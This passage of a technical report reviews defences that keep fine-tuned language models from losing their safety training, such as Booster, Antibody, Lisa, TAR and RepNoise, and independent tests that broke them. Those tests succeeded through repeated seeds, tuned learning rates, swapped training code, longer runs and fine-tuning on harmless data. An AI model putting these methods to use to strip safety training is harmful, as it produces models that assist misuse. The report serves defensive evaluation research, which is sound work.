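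$$g(w) + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp \Delta W\rVert^2, \qquad C_\perp = I - d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

This requires no safety data, only both versions of the model.

The evidence that direction matters is weak. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to $d$, with a cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But in a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and both figures are within half a degree of a right angle. If $d$ is a single direction, $C_\perp$ removes only one dimension, so for an update with a cosine of 0.0006, the penalty covers more than 99.9999% of its squared length. The penalty would then be almost the same as a plain penalty on distance from the starting weights, and it would restrain a harmless update just as much if that update is also nearly perpendicular to $d$.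 A comparison with a plain distance penalty would settle this, but none of the six baselines is one.

AsFT does reduce harmfulness, whatever the reason. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1,000 examples and harmful shares from 0 to 20%, AsFT had an average harmful score of 4.08 and task accuracy of 83.78%, compared with 14.48 and 79.94% for Lisa and 21.52 and 83.26% for plain training. Safe LoRA, which projects the weights towards the alignment direction after training, scored 6.76 with 80.98% accuracy. The gap between AsFT and Safe LoRA was widest at a 20% harmful share, where their harmful scores were 6.0 and 20.0.

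### Antibody: giving suspicious examples less weight

All the methods described so far treat the customer's examples alike. Antibody, presented at ICLR in 2026, is designed to make the model learn less from the harmful ones, and it prepares the model for this during the alignment stage.

The alignment stage uses Booster's penalty, written here as $S(w)$, with an adjustable strength and one extra term:

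$$f(w) + \lambda_t\, S(w) + \lambda_r\, f_r(w')$$

As in Booster, $w'$ is the model after a simulated harmful step. The extra term $f_r$ is the loss on generic refusals at those weights, so it trains the model to go on refusing after some harmful training. The formula for the strength at each step is

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \xi - \frac{\nabla S^\top \nabla f}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\right)$$

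With the default $\xi = 5$, this equals Booster's default of 5 when the two gradients are at right angles. It rises when refusal training works against the penalty and falls when refusal training helps it.

In the user's job, the program asks of each example whether the model finds the supplied answer $y_i$ more or less likely than a stock refusal $y_r$. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1 over the batch:

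$$s_i = \log\frac{p_w(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_w(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a batch has two harmless examples with scores of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −3, and $\tau = 1$, the default. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the harmful example has almost no influence on the update. The program recalculates the weights at every step. As the model gets better at the user's task, the scores of the harmless examples rise and the gap between harmless and harmful scores grows.

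Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with a 20% harmful share. Each cell below gives the harmful score, then task accuracy.

| Task | Plain training | Booster | Lisa | Booster+Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.29 / 92.70 | 14.31 / 92.59 | 22.94 / 92.51 | 2.52 / 91.94 | 1.48 / 93.55 |
| AG News | 34.57 / 85.40 | 15.88 / 86.70 | 20.93 / 84.50 | 1.71 / 83.53 | 1.24 / 87.30 |
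| GSM8K | 23.94 / 10.90 | 9.06 / 16.27 | 5.86 / 9.23 | 1.29 / 12.23 | 1.24 / 15.07 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.48 / 61.43 | 36.91 / 65.24 | 11.44 / 57.62 | not tested | 24.18 / 58.10 |

Antibody is about as safe as Booster+Lisa on the three narrow tasks and gives the customer a better model. On AlpacaEval, however, it was twice as harmful as Lisa, with about the same accuracy. It was also less safe than Booster+Lisa on the narrow task SST2 with Gemma-2-9B, where Antibody had a harmfulness score of 11.30 and Booster+Lisa had 4.10.

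Reweighting accounts for much of the gain. On GSM8K, the adjustable penalty alone lowered the harmful score from 23.94 to 13.02, adding reweighting lowered it to 4.44, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.24. Evidence for the adjustable penalty itself is mixed, since its 13.02 is worse than ordinary Booster's 9.06 in the same setting, but on AG News it lowered Booster's score from 15.88 to 8.97.

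Antibody also withstood longer training better than Booster, and its harmful score stayed below 10 from 10 to 100 epochs. The protection began to weaken when the learning rate, which a provider controls, reached $10^{-4}$, ten times the default.

The weighting could be unfair to some honest customers, because it depends on how surprising an answer is, and an answer can be surprising because it is harmful or because it is new. A hospital's answers about overdoses might be given less weight for the first reason, and something like OpSwap for the second. Long answers may also get less weight than short ones in the same batch, since $p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$, as the formula is written, is the probability of the whole answer and shrinks with every token. A difference of 5 between two scores already makes one weight about 150 times the other. Accuracy on GSM8K, whose answers take several steps, suggests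 that this isn't ruinous when the examples resemble one another, though mixed datasets would be a harder test.

### The bill for each job, and where the protection ends

A constraint on the user's run adds overhead to every fine-tuning job, whereas Booster adds it only once, during alignment. Lisa makes each training step 8.3% longer and uses about 3 GB more memory. Interleaving adds 5% more data, plus a single round of scoring to choose it. Antibody lengthened the standard job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. In the same tests, Booster added 4.09 hours to the alignment stage, so after about 20 jobs, Antibody has added more time in total than Booster.

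These are modest sums for a service that charges for training. The larger limitation is that anyone who downloads the weights, or writes their own loss on a service like Tinker, can leave out the extra term.

A model trained under a constraint may not stay safe afterward either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment only while it is applied, and that a little further training without it brings the misalignment back. The provider's constraint therefore gives very little protection if the customer can download the finished weights.

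Repeated fine-tuning can weaken these constraints even when the provider keeps the weights. Many of the methods measure change from the model that the job started with. If a customer can fine-tune an already fine-tuned model and the reference point resets each time, a series of small permitted changes can add up to a large one. The provider can avoid this by always measuring from its original safe model, but a customer with a legitimate reason to train in several rounds can then change the model less in each.

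## Independent tests: what it means for a defence to hold, and which did

Most of the results so far come from people who designed the defence being tested, or a competing one, and who also chose the attack. In 2025 and 2026, four groups with no stake in Booster published their own attacks on Booster or its relatives. Three of the groups assumed an attacker who has downloaded the weights, and their results are much less encouraging than those in the original papers.

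### What counts as holding

A defence holds if the model is either still safe or no longer capable after an attack whose budget the attacker has chosen. The attacker has no use for a model that keeps refusing, or for one that agrees to everything but writes nonsense.

To put this exactly, let $\mathcal{A}(B)$ be all the attacks that somebody can carry out with budget $B$. Write $H_a$ for the model's harmfulness after attack $a$, $C_a$ for its general ability after the attack, and $C_0$ for its ability before. What matters is the worst case among the attacks that leave the model useful:

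$$H^*(B) = \max\{\,H_a : a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; C_a \ge 0.9\,C_0\,\}$$

The factor of 0.9 is the limit that Hossain and colleagues use. Any such cut-off is a judgement.

Suppose a model has an ability of 0.45, and three attacks bring its harmfulness to 0.05, 0.60 and 0.80, leaving its ability at 0.45, 0.43 and 0.20 respectively. The third attack doesn't count because it reduced the model's ability too much. The worst case is therefore 0.60, while the average across all three attacks is 0.48.

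The undefended baseline has to become harmful under the same attacks, or the attacks were too weak to test the defence. Before any attack, the defended model should also be about as capable as the baseline, since a defence can look strong simply by making the model less capable.

A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so $H^*(B)$ never falls as $B$ grows. A defence that breaks at a small budget therefore breaks at every larger one too, but a defence that survives a small budget may still break at a larger one. Any claim that a defence holds therefore has to include the budget.

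Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this with the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A modest rating like this might be enough for a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets most of the budget, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no time limit.

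Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from earlier research on attacks against neural networks. The check is to plot an attack's success against its length and see whether doubling the length still makes it more successful. Booster fails this check in its own paper, where doubling the upload from 1,000 to 2,000 examples raised the harmful score from 8.3 to 33.6.

### The same attack, run again

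A single run can give a badly wrong impression of a defence. Qi and colleagues showed this by re-examining RepNoise and TAR, using the models that the designers had released and staying within the kinds of attack that each defence was meant to withstand. (Their lead author also led the 2023 study that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples.)

For RepNoise, they first repeated the original attack with the same code, settings and data, but shuffled the order of the training examples. The original code kept the order fixed and always generated the most likely next token, so every run gave the same result. The published result fell within the range of the five shuffled runs. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

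TAR had the same weakness. Before an attack, the TAR model answered about 25% of the multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing. The original paper reported that two of three attacks left accuracy at that level and the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, every attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the model's accuracy before TAR removed the knowledge.

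A short calculation shows how much repetition helps an attacker. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each run succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, an attacker who makes five runs succeeds at least once 67% of the time. A success rate of $p = 0.05$ would look like a very good defence in most experiments, but an attacker who makes 40 runs would still succeed at least once 87% of the time. An evaluator who sees five attacks in a row fail can rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above 45%.

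Rosati and colleagues, who designed RepNoise, themselves report in an appendix that with one random seed the defence withstood three epochs of an attack that broke it within one epoch under another seed. For this reason they left averages over seeds out of their main results, and they used the standard seed of 42 throughout. They also found that an attack with a learning rate nearly four times the highest in their main table raised the defended model's harmfulness to 0.74, close to the 0.73 that the undefended model reached under the strongest attack in that table. Text quality broke down only at still higher learning rates, so the attacker would have had a usable model.

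Whether a defence holds also depends on the training code used to attack it. Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' code with Hugging Face's standard trainer, keeping the same nominal settings. Attacks then made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently than with the original code. Attacks on TAR also became more reliable. Changing the learning-rate schedule alone made one previously unreliable attack on TAR work consistently.

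Averages can hide failures like these. The TAR paper itself reported that an attack with LoRA largely broke the defence, but its main table gave the mean over all the attacks. Qi and colleagues count 28 attacks, 20 of which apply the same approach to the same dataset with different settings. If 27 attacks left accuracy at 25% and the other raised it to 65%, the mean would be only 26.4%.

A test's format can also make a defence look better than it is. An early release of TAR scored at chance when the test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's usual chat format and read its written answers. A later release no longer had this problem but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also made the model answer some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

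Fine-tuning on harmless data could undo both defences. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. TAR's model regained most of its biosecurity accuracy after training on the same data that had been used to preserve its harmless knowledge. An evaluation that uses only harmful data would miss such failures, and an honest user could cause them by accident.

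This evidence covers two defences, and for TAR it covers only the version that removes hazardous knowledge, not the one that preserves refusals. It doesn't show that Booster is equally fragile. But the Booster paper also reports only one number per setting, and runs meant to be identical differed by four to seven points, even though no attacker was searching for the worst run.

### TamperBench: searching for the worst attack

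Hossain and colleagues search over attack configurations instead of repeating runs. Their benchmark, TamperBench, tries 40 configurations of each attack and scores the model by the most damaging one. This estimates $H^*(B)$ from below, because 40 trials may miss the worst case. The nine attacks include fine-tuning on harmless data as well as on harmful data, and TamperBench measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT.

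The test covered seven defences, each built with the default settings from its original paper: Booster, TAR, T-Vaccine, SDD, and three of other kinds called CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune. Applying each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gave 21 defended models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities.

Booster made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. After the malicious attacks, the average harmfulness of each model defended with Booster was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, which was 0.85 for Llama. The same was true of SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune.

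CTRL and T-Vaccine were worse in that they damaged the Llama models before any attack. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing on questions with up to ten options. The attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness, but it's doubtful how much they could help anyone. A rule against losing another tenth of their ability also means little when they have so little left. In its own paper, T-Vaccine reduced fine-tune accuracy by only about 2.5 points, but that measure wouldn't reveal this kind of damage.

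TAR did slightly better. It lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models. Hossain and colleagues also attacked the defended model released with TAR. Its worst-case harmfulness was still 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that 0.27 drop, and wrong answers for the rest.

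That is a large drawback for a small gain, but TamperBench tests how well TAR preserves refusals. TAR's designers had reported only marginal success at this, according to Qi and colleagues, and concentrated on removing hazardous knowledge. TamperBench's experiments don't cover defences that work by keeping such knowledge out of the model.

One released model, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with CRL, gave some protection against accidental loss of safety. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its harmfulness score averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

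### What tuning did for Booster

Default settings may be unfair to Booster, whose protection depends heavily on $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a second implementation of TAR against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. For each of the three models, they

1. searched 40 configurations of the weakened attack for the one that did most damage to the undefended model,
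2. searched the defence's settings for those that best resisted that configuration, and
3. searched again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on the finished model.

The last step lets the attacker respond to the tuned defence. Without it, a low score might mean only that the defence had been tuned to one particular run.

Tuning helped, most of all for Booster on Qwen3-8B, where the harmfulness score under the weakened attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. With Booster on Llama-3-8B, the score also started at 0.56 but fell only to 0.41. With TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The paper doesn't make clear whether the starting scores are for the undefended models or for the defences with default settings. Either way, 0.07 is a low score after a fresh search for attacks, and it is Booster's best result in any of these independent tests.

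But every version, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength LoRA attack, so the same hardened Qwen3-8B that was fairly safe against one attack budget had almost no protection against another.

The tests also show a loss of capability that the Booster paper had missed. With default settings, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14, nearly a third of its original value. Tuning the settings reduced the loss to 0.08. The maths scores compared in the Booster paper were too low to reveal such a loss. Some of it may come from the refusal training that accompanies the penalty, since TamperBench compares the result with the original model and not with a model given plain safety training.

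### Steps claimed and steps withstood

Defences often look far more durable in their own papers than in other people's tests. According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. For example, TAR's designers claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the attacks that Qi and colleagues used lasted 1,000.

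Step counts are hard to compare, however, because batch sizes differ. The attacks on TAR used 32 or 64 examples per step, while the Booster paper used ten and Zloczower and colleagues used eight. A thousand steps of 64 examples train the model on more text than 3,000 steps of eight. The learning rate matters just as much. TamperBench's weakened attack is far shorter than the 2,000 steps in Booster's default test, but settings found by searching for the most damaging ones can do much more harm per step than a fixed, low learning rate. A fairer measure is how much longer an attacker has to train the defended model than the undefended one, with the same settings, to make it equally harmful. In Booster's own experiments on film reviews, it took about twice as long.

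Even the larger step counts would be a small obstacle to a determined attacker. In the Booster paper, the simulated customer's 2,000 steps on a model of 7 billion parameters took six minutes. At that speed, several hundred steps take a minute or two, and 10,000 take half an hour. Training on harmful answers, which are longer than the film reviews used there, would take more time, but probably only hours. A defence that multiplies the attacker's work by ten would be impressive as research but would still leave an open-weight model quick to corrupt.

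### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA, Vaccine and SAM-unlearning to four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. SAM-unlearning was designed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge in a way that resists small weight changes, and they adapted it to harmful answers.

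They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and did the same to the undefended models. Every run used LoRA to fine-tune the model on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. Counting repeats, each run trained the model on 27,000 harmful examples. The longest attack in the Booster paper's upload-size experiment used about 5,000, mixed with nine times as many harmless ones. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on 1,000 unseen prompts, using a StrongREJECT judge, and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

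All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they began, with rises in harmfulness ranging from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaging 0.372. Because the count of 72 includes small rises as well as large ones, the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defences. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, practically the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

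The defences also usually did little to delay the attack. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the same part of the first epoch as in the undefended model. The experiment can't show how short a successful attack could be, because the learning rate was still increasing during the first 337 steps.

The outcomes differed more on the other models. The table gives four cases at the highest learning rate.

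| Model and defence | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | peak of 0.363, ending at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed on Llama-2. The attacker ended up with a more harmful and more capable model than the one the developer released.

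CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, and on Zephyr the attacked model did lose 13% of its ability. That loss is just large enough for TamperBench's rule to exclude the final model. But a model with an accuracy of 0.501 is far from the endless repetition of "error" that CTRAP aims for, and an attacker could have stopped training a little earlier. Most people would call this a failure of the defence too, so the verdict can depend heavily on where the cut-off lies.

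On Qwen3, VAA came closer to the second way of holding, in which the attack leaves a model that is no longer capable. The model's final ability was 0.255, about what guessing would give. But harmfulness peaked earlier in the run, and an attacker who saves the model at intervals would keep a version from around the peak. Whether the defence held therefore depends on how capable that version was.

The best case is VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. But the hardened model's ability was only 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. If guessing scores at least 0.25, as it does when a question has four options or fewer, then VAA kept at most 42% of the ability that Zephyr had beyond guessing. The defence held against this attack, but few developers would want to publish the resulting model. VAA also didn't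 keep the other three models safe, so the objective alone can't explain its success on Zephyr.

Zloczower and colleagues used one seed, one attack dataset and one attack objective. Given what happened with RepNoise and TAR, the single seed is a particular concern for the one apparent success, since another run might have broken that defence. It matters less for the general pattern across 72 runs. The dataset probably helped the defences, because other examples from BeaverTails were also used to build them. A real attacker could vary much more than the length and learning rate, so these models could probably be made to score worse.

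The comparison is less fair to Booster and CTRAP than to the other four. Zloczower and colleagues chose settings for those four by trying several and measuring both harmfulness and ability. For Booster and CTRAP, they ran no such search and used the last version saved before each training run stopped early. In the Booster paper, some poor settings gave worse results than no defence, so these untuned runs can't show how a well-tuned Booster would perform. TamperBench suggests that tuning wouldn't have been enough, since its tuned versions also failed under a strong attack.

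Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that some safeguards, including TAR and SEAM, also fail against methods that need no fine-tuning.

### Tests closer to a fine-tuning service

A failure under a strong attack matters less to a provider that can forbid the attack. For such a provider, the most relevant independent result on Booster comes from TamperBench's weakened attack, which uses short runs and a small share of harmful data. The scores of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B and 0.41 on Llama-3-8B differ enough that a provider would have to test its own model, even after tuning.

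Li and colleagues tested Lisa, which acts during the customer's fine-tuning job, in their survey. They fine-tuned small models on 2,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest film reviews from SST2.

| Model | Harmful score: plain training | Harmful score: Lisa | Task accuracy: plain training | Task accuracy: Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.0 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 90.0 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
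| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.5 | 79.5 | 53.0 | 52.8 |

Lisa lowered the harmful score by 9 to 12.5 points, about as much as in its own paper, but the model still answered more than three quarters of harmful prompts unsafely, so it wasn't usefully protected.

The accuracy figures raise doubts about the test. SST2 has two answers, so 53% is barely better than guessing, and Booster's models had reached 93% on the same task. Either the models never learned the task or the scoring missed their correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that Lisa preserves task performance, but the models in this test showed hardly any.

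They also tested SaLoRA, which restricts LoRA updates to directions at right angles to those it identifies as important for safety. With 5% harmful data, the refusal rate was 16% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 12% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared with 4% and 6% for ordinary LoRA. On harmless Alpaca data, SaLoRA kept refusals at 99% in both models, but ordinary LoRA kept them at 95% and 99%, so there was little damage to prevent.

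The survey's experiments test Vaccine and RepNoise against direct edits to the weights and against hidden triggers. Neither defence was designed to stop these attacks, so the results don't help establish whether either one survives harmful fine-tuning. The experiments don't include Booster.

None of the four groups repeated Booster's original test, in which a provider fixes the learning rate and a customer uploads about a thousand examples. The closest repetitions are in papers that propose competing defences. Antibody, for example, ran a comparison with three random seeds and confirmed that Booster had a large benefit on SST2, but found almost none on AlpacaEval. Researchers proposing a rival defence have little reason to overstate Booster's benefit, so the SST2 result deserves some weight, although it comes from one team's test on a narrow task.

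## Does resistance to a simulated attack imply resistance to a real one?

Booster prepares a model for one step of harmful training, on data that the defender chose. Some of the independent attacks lasted thousands of steps, and most of them worked. Poor settings may explain some of these failures, but there is also a gap in the reasoning that leads from the simulated attack to the real one. Huang and colleagues don't set that reasoning out as an argument, but their design depends on four premises:

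1. Learning from harmful data is what breaks a model's safety training.
2. If one step on harmful data gains little, the steps after it will gain little too.
3. The defender's harmful data resemble the attacker's.
4. The attacker's budget and optimiser stay close to the ones the defender prepared for.

If all four are true, a model that gains little from the simulated step should stay safe during real fine-tuning.

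### Harmless data break safety too

The first premise is too strong, since Cao and colleagues found that harmless data alone weakened refusals in most of their fine-tuned models. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a few examples in a harmless dataset can break safety when their gradients conflict with safety training, but datasets without such examples do comparable damage, so they are not the only cause. The paper traces the problem to late layers of the network, where fine-tuning disturbs the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Cao and colleagues found similar evidence with their probes.

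Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss of safety is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the model's answers to safety-related prompts. They assume that only a few directions in $F$ matter much. If fine-tuning moved a model with $n$ weights a distance $\eta$ in a random direction, the expected loss of safety would be about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$. With billions of weights this would normally be tiny, so harmless training ought to be safe. Springer and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the path of training bends.

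A model with two weights shows how. Let $x$ matter for the user's task and $y$ for safety, let the user's loss be $-x + cxy$, and start at $x = y = 0$. The gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step moves only $x$ and does no harm at all. But once $x$ is positive, the loss has a slope of $cx$ in the $y$ direction, and $y$ starts to move. Treating training as continuous, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx -ct^2/2$ after a short time $t$. If the loss of safety is $\lambda y^2/2$, it comes to

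$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version, in which the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time early in training. The proof assumes that safety depends on a few sharp directions, that the first gradient has almost no component along them, and that the curvature of the user's loss bends the training path towards them. Springer and colleagues call the fragility an intrinsic property of gradient descent, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Where the bending is weak, the theorem guarantees only a little damage. Real datasets also vary a lot in the damage they do. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, for instance, Alpaca did much more damage than school maths.

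The case for Booster doesn't depend much on harmful data being the only cause of lost safety. They are clearly one cause, and a defence against one cause is worth having. But a provider can't treat a low harmful score after fine-tuning on harmful data as evidence that the model will stay safe after fine-tuning on harmless data.

### A gentle slope can end in a steep drop

Huang and colleagues reason that if the simulated step reduces the harmful loss only slightly, real training will also reduce it slowly. However, the penalty depends only on the loss at the defender's current weights and one short step away, so it does not constrain the slope a hundred steps later.

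Take a harmful loss with a single weight:

$$h(w) = \frac{4}{1+e^{-w}}$$

The harmful loss is nearly flat at about 4 when $w$ is large, falls most steeply at $w = 0$, and levels off near zero when $w$ is very negative. If the defender releases the model at $w = 5$, the loss is 3.97 and the slope is only 0.027. Booster's simulated step of length 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.003 there, compared with 0.1 at $w = 0$. The harmful loss is high and the penalty is almost zero, so the defence looks excellent.

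An attacker now runs gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. In the continuous-time approximation, the number of steps needed to reach $w = 0$, where the loss has halved, is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\int_0^5 \frac{dw}{h'(w)} = \frac{1}{4\eta}\Big[e^w + 2w - e^{-w}\Big]_0^5 \approx \frac{39.6}{\eta}$$

That is about 40 steps at a learning rate of 1 and about 4 at a learning rate of 10. (Counting real, separate steps gives slightly over 40 and exactly 6.)

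The first step at a learning rate of 1 lowers the loss by only 0.0007. If every step lowered it by that amount, the attack would need about 2,800 steps, but it takes 40. Stopping the test early would be just as misleading as extrapolating from the first step, because the loss is still 3.94 after 20 steps.

A wide enough plateau would give real protection against plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Starting from $w = 10$, the same attack takes about 5,500 steps at a learning rate of 1. But at $w = 5$ the penalty is already so small that it hardly pushes the defender further out.

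Zloczower and colleagues sketch a similar plateau as one possible reason why defences hold at first and then fail. Nobody has shown that Booster's model is on such a plateau. Its harmful loss starts fairly low, unlike the loss in this example, but its harmful score did rise at an increasing rate as uploads grew. The obvious remedy is to simulate a longer attack, and PATCHER's protection did improve as its simulation grew from 50 steps to 300. However, a longer simulation only postpones the point at which the guarantee runs out.

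### Adam and the size of the gradient

The plateau example uses plain gradient descent, whereas most of the attacks described so far used AdamW. The Adam part of that optimiser changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. If a defence makes every gradient 100 times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both shrink by a factor of 100 and the update hardly changes. On the plateau, Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight by at least roughly 0.1 per step however gentle the slope. It would get from $w = 10$ to zero in about 100 steps or fewer, rather than 5,500.

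This may explain why Booster often helps when harmful examples are mixed with ordinary ones but does nothing when all the data are harmful. The explanation is original to this report, and no experiment has tested it directly.

Suppose the harmless examples in each batch push some weight with a typical strength of 1, sometimes up and sometimes down. The harmful example always pushes it the same way, with a strength of 0.1 in an undefended model and 0.01 in a defended one. Adam divides by about 1 in both cases, so the harmful push moves the weight by about 0.1 of the learning rate per step in the undefended model and 0.01 in the defended one. The defence therefore slows the attack tenfold. Without the harmless examples, Adam divides by 0.1 in the undefended model and 0.01 in the defended one. Both weights then move by the full learning rate at every step, so the defence no longer slows the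 attack.

The experiments by Yi and colleagues fit this explanation well. On both Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B, Booster greatly reduced the harm when a quarter of the data were harmful, but did worse than plain training when all of them were. The tests of PATCHER fit it badly. In them, Booster gave no protection against full fine-tuning on a dataset that was four-fifths maths problems, so ordinary data can't be all that Booster needs. A good test would be to repeat a purely harmful attack with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate instead of AdamW. If the explanation is right, Booster should hold up much better.

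### Harmful data the defender didn't have

Booster and PATCHER both protected less well when the attacker's harmful data came from a collection that the defender hadn't used.

A defence trained against a simulated attack can fail against a real one whose gradients point in a different direction. Suppose the defender's harmful data produce gradients along only one weight, while the attacker's data produce the gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$ across that weight and a second one. Even if the defence completely removes the slope along the first weight, the attacker's gradient keeps 80% of its magnitude.

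In Booster's favour, training on some harmful examples also lowered the loss on others that the model had never seen, which suggests that harmful gradients have a good deal in common. The defence worked with only fifty harmful examples, so a defender could collect a few from each of many sources. These results give reason to expect protection when a customer uploads harmful data by accident, but less reason when an attacker has the weights and can try one dataset after another until something works.

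### Fifteen defences and four models of the attacker

The premise about budget and optimiser is the hardest to justify for an open-weight model, because the defender releases fixed weights and the attacker then chooses how to train them. Zloczower and colleagues argue that nearly the whole field has this problem. They reduce fifteen defences to four loss templates, each of which prepares the model for a limited kind of attacker. The formulas below leave out the terms that preserve general ability.

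| Loss | The attacker it prepares for | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| $\max_{\delta\in\Delta} f(w+\delta)$ | Moves the weights or activations only a short way | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| $f(w) - \beta h(w) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(w)$ | Has to build on the features present at release | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| $f(w) + \lambda R(w')$, with $w'$ the result of a simulated attack | Trains much as the simulation does | Booster, Antibody, TAR, MLAC, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
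| $f(w)$ plus a term coupling harmful learning to lost ability | Follows the harmful gradient that the defender measured | SEAM, SDD |

LoX amplifies the main directions in which safety training moved the weights, without further training. AntiDote trains the model against harmful LoRA adapters that a second network generates, and KT-IPA combines changes to the activations with simulated attacks.

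The simulated-attack template covers methods with opposite aims. In Booster, $R$ measures how much the attacker has gained at $w'$, while in CTRAP it measures how far the model at $w'$ still is from collapse. The boundaries between templates are not strict. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under small disturbances in their tables but describe it among the simulated attacks.

They argue that once training carries the model beyond the region or attack length that the defence was built for, nothing enforces the protection. That is a good reason to distrust a short test, but it can't be used to predict how soon a defence will fail. Every defence uses a finite amount of training, and its protection can extend well past the simulation that produced it, as it does for plain gradient descent starting at $w = 10$ on the plateau. The evidence that protection usually doesn't extend far enough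 comes from their 72 attacks, which covered every template except the one that purges harmful information.

### Flattening the loss lets the attacker take bigger steps

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask what makes any training run fast or slow. (Their lead author also led the work on RepNoise.) The main quantity in their answer is $L$, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Gradient descent has an ideal learning rate of $1/L$. Above that it starts to overshoot, and above $2/L$ it diverges. A number of steps that is always enough to bring the gradient down to size $\epsilon$ is

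$$k = \frac{L^2\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the point that training is heading for. An attack may need fewer steps than this, so a large $L$ doesn't prove by the formula alone that an attack will be slow. The limit on the learning rate matters more. If one direction has a curvature of 1,000 and the direction the attacker cares about has a curvature of 1, the ideal learning rate is 0.001, and it takes almost 700 steps to halve the distance left to go.

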